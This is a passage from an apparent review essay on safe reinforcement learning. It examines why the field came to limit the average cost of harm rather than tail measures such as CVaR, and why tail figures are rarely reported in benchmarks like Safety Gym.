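*SteinGate*, the robot-navigation paper and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* all describe expected cost as the standard or traditional choice. Critics of expected cost have a reason to exaggerate its dominance, but papers that use it describe it in much the same way. This agreement is stronger evidence that expected cost is the default than the number of papers on each side.

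### Where stricter limits remained usual

Outside this line of research, average cost was less dominant. Wachi and colleagues say that control theorists in particular have studied joint chance constraints. Wachi and colleagues also relate almost-sure limits on each step to barrier functions and Lyapunov functions, two tools from control theory. A Lyapunov function measures the distance from a desired state, and the controller must keep reducing that distance. García and Fernández had already pointed to robust control researchers, who aim for satisfactory performance despite errors in the model.

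Kushwaha and colleagues call expected cumulative cost a popular choice in safe reinforcement learning, but they also give examples of requirements that must hold at every moment. A robot arm must never exceed its maximum torque, because doing so even once can cause irreversible damage. A self-driving car must keep a minimum distance from obstacles, and a drone must stay between a minimum and maximum altitude. Their medical example combines a maximum dose at every step with a cap on the probability of death.

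Methods that use these stricter limits also guarantee safety during training more often. Wachi and colleagues' table has 17 entries that limit average cost while the agent learns by interacting with its environment, and only one of them guarantees safety during training. All 4 entries with joint chance constraints do, as do 9 of the 12 with almost-sure constraints. These guarantees rest on assumptions that may not hold for a new robot. For example, one of the chance-constrained methods requires linear dynamics that are known in advance and do not change over time.

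Researchers in formal methods, who use logic and proof to check that a system behaves correctly, often write a safety requirement as a rule in a language such as linear temporal logic. This language can express the order of events, for example that a robot must not enter a room until the door is open. Each run either follows the rule or breaks it, so there may be no total cost to average. Wachi and colleagues say this approach made human knowledge easier to use in reinforcement learning and led to shielding.

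Operations research is a less clear case. Its journals have published work on risk-sensitive criteria, including Borkar's learning rule for exponential utility (*Mathematics of Operations Research*, 2002). But average-cost methods have since reached this field too, as baselines in the 2025 benchmark SafeOR-Gym.

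## Explanations for the choice and what they say about the field

Achiam and colleagues in 2017 and Ray and colleagues in 2019 gave reasons for using constraints and noted that the CMDP was already standard, but neither group explained why a limit on harm should apply to the average cost and not to its tail. Any account of why they chose the mean is therefore partly inference, though the possible explanations make different predictions, and some fit the record better than others.

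### Reusing the tools for reward

An average total cost has the same mathematical form as an average total reward, so an algorithm that estimates one can also estimate the other. If researchers chose average limits for this convenience, the first average-cost algorithms for neural networks should be small extensions of reward algorithms.

CPO fits this prediction well. Achiam and colleagues prove their main theorem for rewards and costs together, and remark that the bounds for costs "follow immediately" from it. They define the value and advantage functions for cost by replacing the reward with the cost function. The resulting update is the TRPO update with an extra constraint.

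CVaR takes more work. The algorithms that Chow and colleagues proposed need an extra threshold ν, and their actor-critic versions also need a state that includes the running cost. Wang and Chapman report that CVaR can take a long time to compute even when the planner knows the model. In earlier work, they compared it with exponential utility on two simulated systems. For a thermostat with one state variable and 12 time steps, the calculation took 2 minutes for exponential utility and 25 minutes for CVaR. For a stormwater system with two state variables and 48 steps, it took 10 minutes for exponential utility and 136 hours for CVaR. They had not optimized the code for speed, but that is unlikely to explain a ratio of more than 800.

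However, the measure that needed little computation in this comparison was exponential utility, not the mean. Both let a planner work from the current state alone, but exponential utility also penalises rare disasters heavily. If ease of planning were all that mattered, exponential utility should have been a serious competitor.

One possible reason why exponential utility wasn't chosen as the limit on harm is mathematical. It takes little compute to optimize when it is the only objective. A Lagrangian method can merge average reward and average cost into one reward per step, but average reward minus a multiple of exponential utility can't be written that way. This is an inference, since none of these researchers gives it as a reason.

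### The need for more data or a model

A batch of training data for Safety Gym's simpler robots contained 30 episodes (30,000 steps), so the worst 5% of a batch is one and a half episodes. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) cites a 2014 paper by Tamar, Glassner and Mannor for the point that CVaR gradients can become noisier in inverse proportion to the tail fraction, a factor of 20 at 5%. Chow and colleagues also assumed finitely many states and actions, while a simulated robot has continuous ones. Robust methods need someone to supply a set of plausible models.

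If a shortage of data was the obstacle, tail constraints should have reached robot tasks later than average constraints and needed more data. They did arrive later, but Yang and colleagues trained Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic for 3 million steps in 2021, compared with 10 million for the 2019 baselines on the same robot. Instead of using more data, they gave up some accuracy by assuming that costs were normally distributed. A shortage of data explains the choices of 2017 and 2019 well, but it is a weaker explanation for those in papers written after 2021.

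### Limits that leave no useful policy

Perhaps researchers avoided strict limits because their agents would have stopped doing the task. If so, reward should collapse when someone tightens the limit.

Tetteh and Fleming saw this happen on PointGoal1, where they tried four kinds of stricter constraint:

- a gate that lets the agent pursue reward only in states from which it expects to be able to stay safe;
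- a remaining budget in the state, as in Sauté RL;
- a multiplier that responds to the costliest of the last ten training episodes, or to the mean cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation;
- a critic that predicts 32 quantiles of the future cost for each state and action, with a penalty on the highest.

None of them brought the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes within the budget of 25. As the penalties increased, the return fell towards zero, while this tail average stayed above about 130 and often rose. When the researchers repeated the test on PointButton1 with two of the four, the tail average stayed between 200 and 420.

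These agents gave up the reward but still caused harm, so excessive caution does not fully describe the result. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to pass to do its task, but they say their experiments do not isolate the cause.

The results were different on their locomotion tasks, where a robot incurs a cost for each time step above a speed limit. On the two tasks with the worst tails, several methods brought the tail within budget without collapsing the return, including ordinary Lagrangian training with a lower budget for average cost. Tetteh and Fleming attribute this to the robots' ability to often produce episodes that are both safe and well rewarded. Whether a tail limit leaves a useful policy therefore depends on the task, and sometimes a designer can meet it by tightening the limit on average cost.

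All of this dates from 2026, so it cannot have influenced CPO or Safety Gym. The researchers may have had similar experiences without publishing them, but nothing in their papers indicates this.

### Costs made of frequent minor contacts

If harm in Safety Gym consists of many small contacts spread across all episodes, the average describes a typical episode well. Ray and colleagues came close to making this argument when they defended the cost rate, writing that "equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk".

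The assumption of an even spread is easy to check. If a robot had an independent 4.7% chance of an unsafe contact at each of 1,000 steps, it would average 47 unsafe steps per episode, and about 59 in the worst tenth of episodes. The TRPO-Lagrangian policies that Tetteh and Fleming tested on PointGoal1 also averaged 47, but their worst tenth averaged 110. The unsafe steps were therefore concentrated in some of the episodes.

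The average could still be good enough for comparing algorithms, provided that it favoured the same ones as the tail. Tetteh and Fleming's figures do not bear this out:

| Task | Lowest average cost | Lowest average in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | CPO: 19 (worst tenth 139) | TRPO-Lagrangian: 110 (average 47) |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian: 51 (worst tenth 455) | TRPO-Lagrangian: 350 (average 87) |
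| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian: 79 (worst tenth 353) | FOCOPS: 246 (average 86) |

A different algorithm comes out ahead on every task. The evidence is weak, because each figure comes from one to four training runs and PointGoal2 and PointButton1 had only two algorithms each. Still, we would expect the opposite if the average were an adequate substitute.

The designers of Safety Gym may have chosen averages because they thought averages were informative on their tasks, even if that belief was mistaken. Hou and colleagues apparently did not consider the built-in costs a good test of rare harm, and replaced them with a small cost for each action plus an occasional large one, so that a policy could stay within its average budget and still have a long tail.

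### Benchmarks and libraries that are cheap to reuse

The *On-Policy Algorithms* documentation for OmniSafe, one of the shared software libraries, gives one command for running the benchmark and another for plotting the results. If this kind of convenience has kept researchers using average cost, even those who care about the tail should end up with average-cost baselines.

Hou and colleagues, for example, took CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, which all limit average cost, from OmniSafe and only had to convert the units of cost. For comparisons with tail-aware methods, they wrote one version of PPO that gives extra weight to the costliest episodes and another that predicts quantiles of cost. They also had to reproduce Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic and check it against its published equations and code.

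Software better explains why the average-cost formulation lasted than why researchers first adopted it, since CPO came out two years before Safety Gym. Average cost also made up a smaller share of the work that Wachi and colleagues listed for 2022 and 2023, when the Safety Gym code had already been available for years.

### Carrying over the habit of averaging

Chow and colleagues wrote in 2015 that expected cumulative cost was the most widely adopted criterion for Markov decision processes. A researcher who has always judged agents by their average return might measure harm the same way without much thought. If so, we would expect authors to present the mean as the natural choice without arguing for it.

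Achiam and colleagues define their cost functions "in analogy to" those for reward. Ray and colleagues say that each constraint function is "defined the same way as an expected return". Wang and Chapman describe a different tradition in the control of safety-critical systems, where engineers usually minimised the maximum cost. Researchers in each tradition seem to have applied their usual measure of performance to safety, which is consistent with habit.

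But someone who chose the mean for convenience would have written the same sentences. No author in this record gives habit as the reason for using the average, and it would be surprising if one did. To distinguish habit from difficulty, we need a case where an alternative to the average is just as easy to use.

### Did they know about the alternatives?

Some of the researchers who made average cost standard also wrote papers on the other measures, so unfamiliarity with those measures does not explain the choice.

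Aviv Tamar, one of CPO's four authors, had co-written the 2014 paper on CVaR gradients and the 2015 paper that linked CVaR to robustness. The CPO paper cites Chow and colleagues' work on percentile risk in three places and describes it as risk-constrained reinforcement learning. The Lagrangian baseline in the CPO experiments uses the same kind of multiplier update as Chow and colleagues' algorithm, but bases it on average cost instead of CVaR.

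Ray and colleagues define both chance constraints and CVaR, and credit both to Chow's group. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the paper, had helped write the 2016 research agenda that listed worst-case and probability criteria.

Yinlam Chow and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, two of the people who knew most about training on the tail, moved in the other direction, towards averages. After developing constraints on CVaR and on probabilities, they published two papers on Lyapunov-based methods, in 2018 and 2019. According to Ray and colleagues, they compared methods in those papers by their curves of expected cost during training. They may have found the tail too difficult, or become interested in safety during training.

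This evidence covers only a few people, though later work followed their choice. Many later authors may have learned about constraints from Safety Gym and never read the earlier work on risk.

### Reporting the tail needs no new algorithm

The difficulty of optimising CVaR cannot explain why so many papers don't report the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. To calculate this figure, a researcher runs the finished policy, sorts the episode costs and averages the highest 5%. The calculation requires no gradient, critic or model of the world, and it works for any policy, regardless of how it was trained.

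Reporting a tail average was not new either. Chow and colleagues had reported the CVaR of each of their policies in 2015, using 10,000 test episodes. Ray and colleagues already had some of the data they needed to do this. They calculated their benchmark's reference costs by averaging over the last five epochs of training. If an epoch is one batch, those epochs contained 150 episodes for the simpler robots, and the worst seven or eight would have given a rough tail average.

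The clearest evidence comes from Keswani and colleagues. They had already solved the harder problem of adjusting their multiplier using the CVaR of episode costs, but according to Tetteh and Fleming, they report the mean on Safety-Gymnasium.

The best reply is that tail averages are noisy, especially with few seeds and few test episodes. Suppose that $m$ is the gap between the CVaR and the value at risk, and $s$ is the standard deviation of costs within the tail. With $N$ independent test episodes, the standard error of the estimated CVaR is approximately

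$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2+(1-\alpha)\,m^2}{N\alpha}}.$$

The table applies this formula at α = 5% to two cost distributions with a mean of 25. One is exponential, so higher costs become steadily rarer, and its CVaR is 100. The other is Policy B's, which has a CVaR of 500.

| Test episodes | Standard error, exponential costs | Standard error, Policy B | Steps, as a share of a 10-million-step training run |
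|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 62% | 1% |
| 250 | 10% | 40% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| 4,000 | 2.5% | 10% | 40% |

If a usable estimate has a standard error of 10%, it takes about 250 episodes for exponential costs and about 4,000 for Policy B. Running 250 extra episodes adds almost nothing to a training run. Running 4,000 takes significant computation, though the policy does no learning during these episodes and they can all run at the same time.

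Many questions need less precision. On PointGoal1, the lowest tail average that Tetteh and Fleming measured was 4.4 times the budget, so a standard error of 16% would not change the conclusion. A hundred episodes are too few only when the harm comes from very rare disasters, and then the mean is unreliable too. After 100 episodes, Policy B's average cost and its CVaR both have a standard error of 62%, because both estimates depend on how many disasters happen to occur.

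Extra test episodes do not reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between training runs, and most papers have only a few runs. But those differences affect the average as well. With three seeds, Tomilin and colleagues' confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the mean. If tail averages varied between runs by the same proportion, estimating each run's tail average from 1,000 episodes would widen that interval to less than 41% either side for exponential costs and about 46% for Policy B. Tail averages may vary more than that, which would be a reason to publish the interval alongside the estimate.

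Noise therefore justifies caution about small differences in the tail, but not leaving the tail out. Authors may have other reasons for omitting it. They may follow the tables in earlier papers, out of habit or to keep their figures comparable, or they may prefer not to publish a number that makes their method look dangerous. The missing figures don't show which reason applies.

### From the record to a preference

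Someone might conclude from this history that the field prefers average-case benchmarks. The argument has four premises:

1. Most methods that limit a separate cost limit its average, and the main benchmarks report averages.
2. The researchers who established this practice knew about other measures.
3. They could have used those measures at a reasonable cost.
4. Researchers who could have used another measure, and did not, preferred the average.

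There is good evidence that constrained reinforcement learning favored average limits, but stricter limits remained common in control theory and formal methods. The authorship record supports the claim about what researchers knew, at least for the most influential ones.

The claim that tail limits could be used with reasonable effort is true for evaluation but doubtful for training. In 2017, nobody had shown how to train a large neural network under a CVaR constraint on a robot task, and the attempts in 2026 still failed on some navigation tasks. Reporting the tail, however, took little effort even in 2017.

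Inferring researchers' preferences from what they report is the weakest step. A researcher who would like to see tail figures may still report averages, because reviewers expect them and earlier papers give no other figures for comparison. If everyone reasons this way, the whole field reports averages even if hardly anyone prefers them. None of the papers discussed here claims that the mean is the best measure of harm.

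A competing explanation is that researchers took the tractable case first. Achiam and colleagues had a different ambitious goal, which was for every policy during training to respect the limit, and they pointed out that no existing method guaranteed this in continuous problems. Using an average cost made that goal approachable. Ray and colleagues mentioned chance constraints and CVaR as extensions of the CMDP, which suggests they saw them as next steps.

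If this reading were right, researchers would have moved on to harder measures once they had working methods for the average. Many did from 2021 onwards, although average-cost methods still often miss their budgets. This reading therefore explains the history of training better than a preference for averages does. It does not explain the results tables, because a tail average was never harder to report than an overall average. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that researchers first trained on averages largely because it was easier, and that convention has since kept the tail out of their results. Even this is inferred from what they did rather than from any reasons they gave.

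Better evidence would come from a benchmark whose maintainers calculated the tail average automatically. If authors still left it out of their papers, neither difficulty nor a lack of comparable figures could explain the omission.

### Who specifies the harm?

Critics who say that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour would see the choice between the mean and the tail as less important. If the designer forgets to assign a cost to breaking a vase, breaking it adds nothing to the average, the CVaR or the maximum.

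These critics usually want agents to learn what people value from human feedback, and Ray and colleagues reply that the same techniques can learn a cost function. They also argue that learning algorithms tend to need less data when they exploit the known structure of a problem, such as a division into "do"s and "don't"s. They describe these benefits as conjectures, and their experiments did not test them because all the costs were written by hand.

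The reply is an argument for separate costs, but it applies equally to every measure in this comparison, because a designer could limit either the mean or the tail of a learned cost function.

The objection does affect that choice in another way, because a designer can build an aversion to disasters into the cost itself. Wang and Chapman describe expected utility, which averages a function of the total cost instead of the cost itself. If the function rises more and more steeply, high totals count disproportionately. Squaring the episode cost, for example, gives

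$$\mathbb{E}[C_A^2]=25^2=625,\qquad \mathbb{E}[C_B^2]=0.025\times1{,}000^2=25{,}000.$$

A limit of 1,000 on this average would allow Policy A and reject Policy B, which a limit on the average number of unsafe steps cannot do. The mean is a poor guide to disasters only when the cost fails to reflect how bad they are. But the designer has to decide how bad they are. Squaring treats one episode with 1,000 unsafe steps as 40 times worse than 40 episodes with 25 each, and the mathematics does not show whether 40 is the right number.
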